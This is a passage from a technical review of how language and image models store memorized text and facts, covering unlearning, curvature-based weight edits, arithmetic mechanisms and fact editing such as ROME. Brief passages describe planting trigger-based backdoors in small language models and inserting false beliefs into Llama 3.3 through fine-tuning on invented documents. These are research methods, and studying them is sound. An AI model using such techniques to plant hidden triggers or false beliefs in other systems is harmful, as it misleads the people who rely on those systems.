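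Successful masking shows that a small set of weights is necessary for reciting the passages and less important for other text, but not that the passages were stored only there. A model with billions of weights has an enormous number of possible masks, and the training procedure searches for one that has the desired effect. Breaking one step in retrieving a passage could have that effect just as well as deleting the passage.

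Huang and colleagues tested three earlier unlearning methods on GPT-Neo 125M: raising the loss on the memorized passages, retraining a small share of the weights, and pruning neurons. After applying each method, they prompted the model with the original openings of the passages, openings that started or stopped at a different point, and openings with a word replaced by a similar one. With the first two methods, the model reproduced the full 50 tokens for 22% of the passages when given the original openings, and for 56% when the altered openings were also tried. Neuron pruning was more robust, but the model often responded to altered openings with repetitive text. Much of the memorized text was still in the model, and the methods had mainly stopped the original openings from retrieving it.

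### Whether arbitrary material is easier to isolate

An item that has little in common with the rest of a model's knowledge should overlap less with it in storage, so the most arbitrary items should be the easiest to locate and remove. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested this in *Memorization Sinks*, then proposed a training method that keeps memorized text in separate neurons.

Researchers trained small models on 20,000 simple children's stories, each of which appeared once. In one version of the training data, they added 100 ordinary stories, each repeated 128 times. In the other, they added 100 stories with a sequence of random tokens attached to each, also repeated 128 times. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the repeated material and switched them off.

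Ghosal and colleagues used integrated gradients to remove the random sequences very effectively, with little damage to the model. The method was much less effective on the ordinary stories. A second method, based on pruning, had trouble with both kinds of text and, like integrated gradients, did more damage when the repeated text was natural. They conclude that memorized text is not naturally isolated in particular neurons unless it is highly atypical.

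They explain this with a simplified two-layer linear network. The network could memorize an item by reusing the directions it already uses for general patterns, or by using separate directions that nothing else uses. They prove that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent does not reach the solution that uses only separate directions. This is because gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights, and reusing strong existing features requires smaller changes than building new ones. Removing the item therefore disturbs directions that the general patterns also use.

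This seems to conflict with Farné and colleagues' random-feature learner, which had plenty of spare directions for facts. But its facts were random labels on inputs that barely resembled one another, so they were more like the random sequences than the stories. An ordinary story shares its vocabulary, grammar and plot with thousands of others, so the changes made to memorize it may fall largely on directions those stories also use.

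Experiments by Sakarvadia and colleagues give mixed support to the prediction. They planted "noise" (passages with some tokens randomly changed) and "backdoors" in small language models trained on Wikipedia. The backdoors were closer to a rule, since the model had to repeat one fixed token after a certain trigger. All five methods that switch off neurons eliminated the noise but had no effect on the backdoors. In models trained on number sequences, however, the difference partly reversed. Switching off the most active neurons removed both completely, but accuracy fell from 97% to 87% after removing noise and stayed at 96% after removing backdoors.

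How often a passage appears in the training data also matters. Eichin and colleagues compared passages that appeared more than five times with rarer ones. Training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned about the frequent passages, which may be why the model needed to see them so often. It had almost no net effect on the rare passages. That would fit the prediction if the rare passages were arbitrary and had directions of their own, but many may not be arbitrary. Huang and colleagues examined apparently rare passages that Pythia-6.9B could recite and found that 54% followed a template. Most of the others were variants of more common text or continued an obvious pattern.

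An item can be easy to remove without being stored in one place. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens of some passages to destroy their structure, the model memorized those passages less well on average. The tokens it did recall from this more arbitrary text depended on more of the opening tokens that trigger recall. In Maini and colleagues' network, the few neurons behind wrong labels were scattered over several layers. The evidence supports the prediction best when "localized" means that researchers can remove an item without much damage to the rest. It gives little reason to expect the item to be in one layer or neuron.

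### Which disagreements are real

Some of the conflicting claims about where memorization is located answer different questions. Maini and colleagues say that memorization is confined to a few neurons and also that it is spread across the network. Both can be true because those few neurons can be in many different layers.

The dispute over lower and upper layers comes partly from differences in method. Stoehr and colleagues, like Eichin and colleagues, measured where changes to the weights would affect a passage. Dentan and colleagues looked at which attention patterns distinguish one kind of passage from another, and did not examine the MLPs or switch anything off. Lower layers could recognize the opening of a passage while upper layers determine the next word. But Menta and colleagues got their result by switching off upper layers, so the difference in methods may not explain the whole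 dispute. Switching off lower and upper layers separately for guessed and recalled passages would help resolve it, and Dentan and colleagues suggest a similar experiment.

Researchers disagree over whether memorized text can be removed from an ordinary model without harming its general abilities. Sakarvadia and colleagues describe BalancedSubnet as fast and precise. Huang and colleagues expect clean removal to be very difficult because models recite text using the same computations they use for other text, and Ghosal and colleagues argue that training produces this overlap. BalancedSubnet's results are compatible with both views. It raised perplexity by about 5% in the smaller Pythia model but by 17% in the larger one, and some passages remained. The altered openings that exposed surviving text in GPT-Neo would directly test how much BalancedSubnet removes, but Huang and colleagues used them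 only on earlier methods.

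## Separating memorization from reasoning by the curvature of the loss

Memorized text and a model's other abilities share neurons and weights, so removing directions in weight space might do less damage than removing individual neurons or weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on the MLP weights of trained models. They ranked directions by loss curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction, and deleted the flattest ones.

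### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Training leaves a model near a low point of the loss, so a small step of length *t* along a direction with curvature *c* raises the loss by about ½*ct*². A step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.5 if the curvature is 100, and by about 0.025 if it is 5.

In earlier work, *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy found that the loss curved more sharply around training images that a network had memorized more. They changed the image rather than the weights, but the intuition is similar. A memorized answer depends on a precise match, so even a slight change can break it. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that average curvature indicates when an image generator starts to reproduce its training images, but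 an image's own curvature does not predict how often the generator copies it.

Merullo and colleagues look for memorization in the flattest directions because they average the curvature over many examples, and a direction that is sharply curved for one item can be flat on average. Suppose a model has memorized 100 items, and each has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and zero along the other items' directions. The average curvature along each of these directions is 100 ÷ 100 = 1. A direction that all the items share, with a curvature of 5 for each, has an average of 5. A step of 0.1 along one item's own direction raises that item's loss by 0.5 but the average loss by only 0.005, so deleting that direction ruins the model's recall of the item with little effect on the average.

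With 10,000 items instead of 100, the average curvature along each private direction falls to 0.01, while the shared direction stays at 5. But if ten of the original 100 items used the same sharp direction, its average would be 10, twice that of the shared one. The ranking depends on how many examples rely on a direction and how strongly. A low average means that few examples rely on the direction or that they rely on it only weakly. It can't distinguish a memorized passage from a rule that seldom applies.

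### How the edit works

Calculating curvature exactly is impractical for a large model. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million weights, and a table with an entry for every pair of them would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which replaces this table with two much smaller ones. They edit each matrix, **W**, in five steps:

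1. They run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each token, they record the activations that enter the matrix, **a**, and the gradients of the loss at its output, **g**. They compute the loss against tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so the text needs no labels.
2. They average the products of every pair of activations to get the matrix **A**, and the products of every pair of gradients to get **G**.
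3. They find the eigenvectors of both matrices. These are directions at right angles to one another, each with an eigenvalue that measures the average squared size of the data along it. **A** has eigenvectors **v**ⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ, and **G** has eigenvectors **u**ᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ.
4. They rewrite **W** as a sum of pairs, **W** = Σ Cᵢⱼ**u**ᵢ**v**ⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = **u**ᵢᵀ**Wv**ⱼ. Each pair is one direction in the space of weights, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ.
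5. They keep the pairs with the largest λᵢμⱼ until these add up to a chosen share of the total, set the remaining Cᵢⱼ to zero, and rebuild the matrix.

K-FAC works because the gradient for a single weight is the product of one entry of **g** and one entry of **a**. The exact calculation would average products of four numbers, two gradients and two activations. K-FAC averages the product of the two gradients and the product of the two activations separately, then multiplies the averages to get the approximation **G** ⊗ **A**. This ignores any tendency for particular gradients and activations to occur together.

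For example, a small matrix with λ values of 4 and 1 and μ values of 3 and 1 has four pairs, with curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of the curvature requires only the first pair. Keeping 75% requires the first two, which hold 80%. The choice does not depend on the size of Cᵢⱼ, so the edit can delete a large component of the weights if that component lies along a flat direction.

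### Memorized text in OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights and public training data. Before editing the model, they checked whether the flat directions were more active on memorized text than on other text. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions were 23.1% more active on memorized text, while the 10% with the highest curvature were 26% more active on text the model had not memorized. The bands in between followed the same trend, with flatter bands relatively more active on memorized text.

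They then searched for the layers and settings that worked best. The final edit kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. They tested it on memorized passages from the training data, where the model saw 64 tokens and had to produce the next 48, and on 512 memorized historical quotations, where it had to produce the last eight tokens.

For comparison, they applied BalancedSubnet, which learns a mask that switches off weights needed for chosen passages. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into directions ordered by their strength in the matrix, without using any data. The SVD edit removed the weakest half of the directions in one matrix in layer 21 and a very small share of those in the other two matrices.

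| Method | Training passages recited | Quotations completed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

None of the methods had used the test passages, but BalancedSubnet had been trained on others from the same source. It did almost as well as the curvature edit on the test passages but much worse on the quotations. This comparison favours the curvature edit for suppressing recitation in general. But BalancedSubnet is designed to remove particular passages, and a developer with that aim might prefer to keep the quotations.

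The small advantage over SVD raises doubts about how much curvature matters here. SVD did about as well on both kinds of text and had slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions in a weight matrix may happen to line up with the main directions of its input, but did not test this directly. The methods differed more in the one-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, which completed 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit, 39.6% after SVD and 57.0% after BalancedSubnet. However, BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity of the three in that model.

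After the edit, the larger model continued the first sentence of *Harry Potter* almost word for word but placed Privet Drive in London. It still completed the opening of the US Constitution correctly.

Merullo and colleagues also used the altered openings that had exposed surviving text in GPT-Neo. The edited OLMo-2 reproduced an average of 6.6 tokens exactly with the original openings and 13.3 with the altered ones. BalancedSubnet's averages were 4.6 and 9.8. For two of the older methods, the averages had risen from 19 to 35 tokens and from 23 to 36. Both newer methods therefore suppress recitation more thoroughly, although changing the opening still roughly doubles the number of tokens the model recites.

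### Wrong labels in image models

Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet photographs with 10% of the labels assigned at random, so they knew exactly which answers it had to memorize. The classifier was a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers edited the MLPs in its first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

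| Method | Wrong labels still given | True labels given for those images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

Here the curvature edit did clearly better than SVD. It removed most of the memorized labels, and the network then gave the true label for two-thirds of the mislabeled images, though it had never seen the true labels for those images in training. The network must already have had the general knowledge needed to classify them, but the memorized labels overrode it. Similarly, a reading network that loses the memorized pronunciation of *pint* pronounces it to rhyme with *mint*. The edit also made the network more accurate on new images, although a network trained without random labels was more accurate still, at 77.2%.

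Merullo and colleagues varied weight decay, a common training setting that pulls weights towards zero. More weight decay usually separated memorized and ordinary images more sharply along the curvature directions.

### What survives the edit

Many of a language model's abilities fall between reciting a passage and reasoning about a new problem. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited OLMo-2 7B on a range of these abilities and compared its scores with the original model's. In a closed-book test the model has to answer from memory, and in an open-book test the prompt contains the relevant text.

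| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example: score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4%, 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0%, 72.0% |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% | TriviaQA without an article: 78.0%, 64.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5%, 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Historical quotations: 99.9%, 16.1% |

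The most informative comparison is between the two versions of TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. The edited model lost about 17% of its score when it had to remember the answer, but only 5% when it could find the answer in an article. Its ability to understand and answer questions was therefore mostly intact.

The evidence on logical reasoning is less uniform than the ranges in the table suggest. The gain on Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with words such as "and" and "not", was 12 more correct answers out of 250. The score on a task that involves following directions fell from 70.8% to 62.4%. Even so, the average score over 27 difficult tasks, most of which involve little arithmetic, fell only from 49.9% to 47.5%.

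A model can stop reciting memorized text without losing this much factual recall and arithmetic. BalancedSubnet left closed-book TriviaQA at 76.6% and GSM8K at 61.0%. The curvature edit causes larger losses because of the directions it removes.

The effect also varied across the 26 relations Merullo and colleagues tested, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. Accuracy on the most common relations changed by only a few points in either direction, but accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. They ordered the relations by how regularly an earlier OLMo model represented them, so the ordering is only a rough guide to frequency in OLMo-2's training data. The result is still consistent with curvature being averaged over texts. If few texts in the sample mention chief executives, the directions needed for those facts will have low average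 curvature, even if the model recalls them reliably.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that averaging can rank rules low too. They trained small networks on a mixture of tasks, each with its own simple rule. In their theory, a feature's usefulness is its strength multiplied by its task's share of the examples. A feature with a strength of 4 scores 0.01 if its task makes up 0.25% of the data, while a feature with a strength of 0.1 scores 0.05 if its task makes up half. A network with limited room keeps the highest-scoring features, and a larger network also has room for those of rare tasks. They did not study curvature edits, but an edit that ranks directions by a similar average could delete a rare rule along with memorized text.

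### Why arithmetic breaks

Arithmetic follows exact rules, as logic does, but the edit damaged it more than logic and more than most facts. On a set of difficult exam questions, editing lowered the model's score from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but left it at about 26% in computer science.

One word problem concerns three cities with 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original model worked out the three numbers and gave the correct total, 260. The edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning but added the numbers incorrectly and gave 220.

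The simplest explanation Merullo and colleagues consider is that the model has memorized many sums. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, the company where they did the research, compares this to the way people rely on multiplication tables. The model would have plenty of room, since at 2 bits per weight a table of all the sums of two numbers below 100 would fill only about 38,000 of its seven billion weights.

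The model may instead use many narrow heuristics, each of which helps with some arithmetic problems. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found evidence of this in four language models. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to answer most arithmetic questions. They could match 91% of these neurons to a recognizable pattern. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others can respond because the first number is even. Each makes the correct answer, 158, slightly more likely, and together they usually make it the most likely answer.

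Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the sums that the heuristic covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums usually fell less. They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorized list of answers. Such neurons could easily depend on low-curvature directions, since each one matters for only a fraction of sums, and sums are a small part of ordinary text.

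The heuristics apply across different ways of writing a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared arithmetic problems written as symbols, words and Python code in three Llama-3 models, and found a small group of neurons that the models used for all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

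The model might also have precise, general mechanisms that it seldom uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number by its position on a line and on several circles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* is at an angle of 360° × *n*/*T*. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100.

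On the circle with period 10, adding 47 and 38 means making 7/10 of a turn and then 8/10, which ends at 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle with period 100, the turns are 47/100 and 38/100, which end at 85. That circle gives the full answer, but 85 and 86 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could confuse them. The circles with shorter periods help distinguish them, because the two numbers are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and opposite each other on the circle with period 2.

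When Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild*). Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes the part responsible, an "addition module" in layer 18 that also handles sums and days of the week. When the researchers changed the position on the circles, the month in the answer changed as expected, but only if they made the circles many times larger than normal.

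The machinery a model uses for addition is closer to a rule than to a list of facts, but removing flat directions could still damage it. Few tokens in ordinary text require addition, so its average curvature could be low. Addition may also tolerate little error, whereas a model can often choose correctly between "true" and "false" when its activations are slightly off. *The Shape of Addition* attributes arithmetic mistakes to noise inside the model that pushes a continuous quantity past the boundary between one digit and the next.

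These accounts overlap. A neuron that responds when an answer is divisible by 5 is a heuristic by Nikankin and colleagues' definition, but it may also be using the circle with period 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the activity of individual neurons in GPT-J in terms of the circles, and the neurons in Llama's addition module can be grouped by the circle they use. The main disagreement is over whether such parts form one algorithm or a loose collection of heuristics.

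None of these studies examined OLMo-2 or measured the curvature of the directions behind its arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why the edit harms some tasks more than others, and note that uncommon directions may hold precise and sophisticated structure rather than memorized material. One test would be to find the number circles in OLMo-2, apply the edit, and check whether the circles become less accurate. If the circles stayed accurate, researchers could look for damage to neurons that cover particular ranges of numbers or particular sums.

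Arithmetic can also be the general pattern in a network, with memorized material as the exception. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping back to 0 after 112. They replaced up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. The networks memorized the wrong answers and often failed on new sums. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave-like pattern in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect. Keeping only selected whole neurons worked less well, because the same neurons held both the rule and the memorized answers.

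Every example in that network's training data is a sum, so the rule for addition applies to all of them, whereas most of OLMo-2's training examples have nothing to do with addition. Subject matter alone therefore does not determine how a network stores what it learns.

### A follow-up in smaller networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested whether the separation depends on the K-FAC approximation. Their networks were much smaller, so they could calculate the curvature of each layer exactly, using the Fisher information that K-FAC estimates. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels.

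In the first layer, keeping only about 45 of the sharpest directions left accuracy on photographs close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no cutoff could separate them. Merullo and colleagues had succeeded by editing both the first and last layers of their image model, so which layers to edit seems to depend on the network or on what it memorized.

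The results also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they measured curvature across the whole network using only correctly labeled photographs, the sharpest directions were mostly used for the real task. When they included the mislabeled photographs, the directions mixed knowledge of the real task with memorized labels, although some individual layers still separated the two. This is a practical problem because a developer may not know which training examples are labeled correctly.

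The researchers also trained small transformers to infer a hidden linear rule from examples in the prompt. When the training data contained only a few rules, the models first became good at new rules, then memorized the training rules and got worse at new ones. Keeping only the sharpest directions in the final model's second MLP closed about half of the gap between that model and the best earlier version on new rules. The same edit to the neighboring attention layer only made the model worse. The flat directions therefore held specific memorized rules, while the sharp ones supported a more general ability to infer rules.

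A simple linear model in the same paper shows why an edit can improve a network and also where it will go wrong. The model learns from *n* examples with *r* useful features and *d* "barcode" features, which are random numbers that help only to identify individual examples. Some labels are wrong, and the model uses the barcodes to fit them. Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the error on new examples by

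(variance of the label noise) × *d* / (*n* − *r* − *d* − 1)

With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 200 barcode features, the reduction is about a quarter of the noise variance, assuming the researcher knows which features are barcodes. An edit based on curvature has to identify them, and it can separate a useful feature only if the feature's variance is above 1 + √(*d*/(*n* − *r*)), or about 1.45 in this example. The barcodes have a variance of 1, so a useful feature with a variance between 1 and 1.45 is stronger than any barcode, but the edit can't distinguish it from them and removes it too. Rare facts and seldom-used rules in a language model may be vulnerable for a similar reason.

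### Limits of the edit as a way to remove knowledge

Merullo and colleagues' edit removes whatever the model rarely uses when processing the sampled text. This includes the names of chief executives and some of the model's ability to add, but the edit may leave a widely repeated passage in place. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish this kind of edit from unlearning because it cannot delete a chosen example. When they instead removed the directions that mattered most for one noise image, accuracy on the noise images as a group fell from 100% to 75.6%. The same procedure was more precise on mislabeled photographs, where the group's accuracy stayed at 99.8%.

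The edit also needs some labeled data. Computing the curvature requires only ordinary text, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and what share of the curvature to keep. They edited only MLPs, and in the language model only those in three of 32 layers. Other layers and the attention weights may hold memorized text too. K-FAC's estimates may be unreliable for the flattest directions, although Merullo and colleagues do not expect this to affect the edit.

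Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect some memorized text to return after further training. They did not retrain the edited models to measure how much would return.

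## Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing lets a developer target one fact, unlike the curvature edit, which deletes whatever a model rarely uses. This allows a more direct test of how rules and facts differ. If an arbitrary fact shares little with the rest of a network's knowledge, changing it should have little effect elsewhere. Changing a rule, however, should disrupt every case that relies on it.

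### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing and the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues later used on GPT-J, adds noise to a prompt's subject, then restores activations from the noise-free run to test which ones bring back the right answer. Meng and colleagues restored one token at one layer at a time and averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject brought back 8.7 points, the largest effect at that token. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token had an effect that peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

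Meng et al. (2022) concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies this information to the last token of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### The rank-one edit

ROME changes the second weight matrix of one MLP, **W**. It treats the matrix as a memory that turns a key, the pattern of activations in the MLP's hidden layer, into a value, the MLP's output. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

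1. It finds the subject's key, **k**\*, by running the model on about 50 short random openings followed by "The Space Needle" and averaging the hidden activations at the last token.
2. It searches for a value, **v**\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's normal output at that token. The search also tries to preserve the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", so that the building remains a building.
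3. It changes the matrix so that **k**\* produces **v**\*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

**W**′ = **W** + (**v**\* − **Wk**\*)(**C**⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ / (**k**\*ᵀ**C**⁻¹**k**\*)

The matrix **C** records which hidden activations tend to occur together, estimated from Wikipedia text. If **C** is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the output for any other key **k** changes by

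(**v**\* − **Wk**\*) × (**k**\* · **k**)

Each prompt's output therefore changes by a fraction of the edit equal to the overlap between its key and the edited key. Suppose the output is a single number, negative for Seattle and positive for Paris, and the edit raises it from −2 to 3 for the key (1, 0). Two other Seattle landmarks also start at −2. The first has the key (0.1, 0.995), which overlaps the edited key by 0.1, so its output rises by a tenth of the change to −1.5 and the answer is still Seattle. The second has the key (0.9, 0.436), so its output rises by nine tenths of the change to 2.5 and the answer becomes Paris.

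**C** reduces the overlap that comes from directions many keys share. For example, the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) overlap by 0.6, so without **C**, an edit to the first would pass on 60% of its change to the second. If the average squared activation is nine times as large along the first coordinate as along the second, **C** reduces this to about 10%. ROME thus tends to write new facts into input directions that ordinary text uses little. Apart from scaling, **C** is the same kind of matrix as the **A** in Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit.

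### Spill-over to other facts

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to measure spill-over. It contains 21,919 false statements to insert into models, each with rewordings and with questions about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. For instance, after an edit that places Paris in another country, the model should still answer that Marseille is in France. The table shows how often GPT-J preferred the desired answer to the alternative.

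| Method | New answer | New answer, reworded prompt | Old answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Of these methods, only ROME changes the fact across different wordings while leaving most similar facts unchanged. Overlapping keys would explain the small loss on facts about similar subjects. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes the side effects of editing mainly to correlations between facts in a model's internal representations.

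Overlap is a bigger problem for other facts about the same subject. GPT-J processes "The Space Needle" before the words that show whether the prompt is about the building's city, height or architect, so all three prompts produce the same key and receive the whole change. Only the choice of **v**\* can protect the other answers, and the search for it checks just one other prompt.

Some edits also make the model worse at predicting unrelated text. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to an average of 44.5. In Llama-3.2, a newer model with three billion weights, perplexity rose only from 9.46 to 9.59.

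### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and found that edits generalized best to rewordings in the middle layers, roughly where the average tracing effect was strongest. They took this as evidence that the facts were stored there. But averages can agree even if tracing is uninformative about individual facts, and when Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact, they found almost no relation between a layer's tracing effect and how well edits to that layer worked. Many facts traced to layers well outside the range that editing methods normally change, yet edits within that range still worked.

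Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that might suit tracing better. Besides inserting a false answer, they erased the right answer, strengthened it, or replaced it with the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy. In a fifth task, the closest match to tracing, they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Across four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, even though there was much more left to explain than in the original experiment, where nearly every edit had worked.

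One possible reason is that tracing does not give a stable location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layers 16, 12 and 20 using three different wordings of the prompt. If the result depends this much on wording, it can hardly identify the best layer for an edit that has to work for every wording.

Results are mixed for diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the correlation between tracing and editing across layers was 0.98 for LLaDA and 0.33 for Dream. These figures compare whole layers, as Meng and colleagues did, so even the 0.98 does not contradict the fact-by-fact result. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that later work confirmed Hase and colleagues' finding in more models, and proposes choosing layers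 by their gradients instead.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* argues that location does matter, but that tracing identifies the wrong components. Methods that measure effects on the final answer may pick out components that put many different facts into words, and editing those may leave the fact itself in place. The researchers instead trained probes to predict athletes' sports from each layer's activations, and chose the MLPs where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs to associate some athletes with a different sport. These edits held up better in multiple-choice questions than edits guided by tracing, which often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. So an edit made almost anywhere may succeed on its own prompt, but its location may still affect how well it holds up.

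A successful edit is weak evidence that the edited part of the model is where the fact is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a model answer more truthfully by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Making the best possible change to the 16 heads that probes had picked out worked about as well as fine-tuning every layer's attention output, but changing 16 random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective, and none of the five had scored well with the probes. Truthfulness is a broad tendency rather than a fact, but the same caution applies to edits of facts.

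### Facts that should follow from an edit

If Lionel Messi moves to a club in another country, his league and country of residence probably change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models update such related facts after an edit. It counted only successful edits, and only test questions whose answers the model knew before the edit. The table shows four of the paper's six tests for ROME in GPT-2, with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling as the example.

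| What should happen | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences follow | The new sibling also has Prince as a sibling | 26.5% |
| The new fact combines with facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| The new fact combines with facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6% |

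The last row is consistent with the problem of shared keys, since most other facts about the subject were lost. Edits carried over well only to other names for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting.

Adding a sentence beginning "Imagine that" to the prompt, without changing any weights, worked much better. In LLaMA, an early model from Meta, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. The models could therefore draw many of these inferences when the prompt contained the new fact.

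Even when an edit failed to produce the right inference, it often changed the model's answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. The model gave its old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer or no real answer.

More recent tests have found similar weaknesses. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes edited models that return to the original fact when given carefully designed prompts. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that a model failed on negated prompts after an edit changed an actress's mother tongue from French to English. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the 2025 benchmark QAEdit showed that edits can also succeed less often when people ask natural questions and the model answers freely.

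Editing a fact can also change the facts that follow from it if the training is broader. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) inserted 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One claim was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME, with fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without stating it, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit rarely affected the answers, but fine-tuning often did.

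The fine-tuned model may have learned some consequences of the claim directly from the training documents, rather than inferring them all. The documents came from a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, and that description included some of the claim's implications.

### Replacing a fact or overriding it

The overlap formula suggests why an isolated edit often fails to reach related facts. If an edit moves Rome to France, the Colosseum should move too, but a prompt about the Colosseum produces a different key, which may receive little of the change. The new fact can matter only if the model works out the Colosseum's country by way of Rome, and does so before or at the edited layer. A model that stores the Colosseum's country separately need not do this. Meng and colleagues note that even the two directions of one association are separate, so after an edit to the Space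 Needle's location, the model still needs a second edit to change its answer about Seattle's landmark.

This failure does not show whether the original fact was stored locally. If the model had separate records for Rome and the Colosseum, perfectly replacing the first would leave the second intact. The same failure would occur if the edit overrode the model's information about Rome without removing it. ROME's search for **v**\* accepts any value that produces the new answer, without testing whether the old value contained the old answer.

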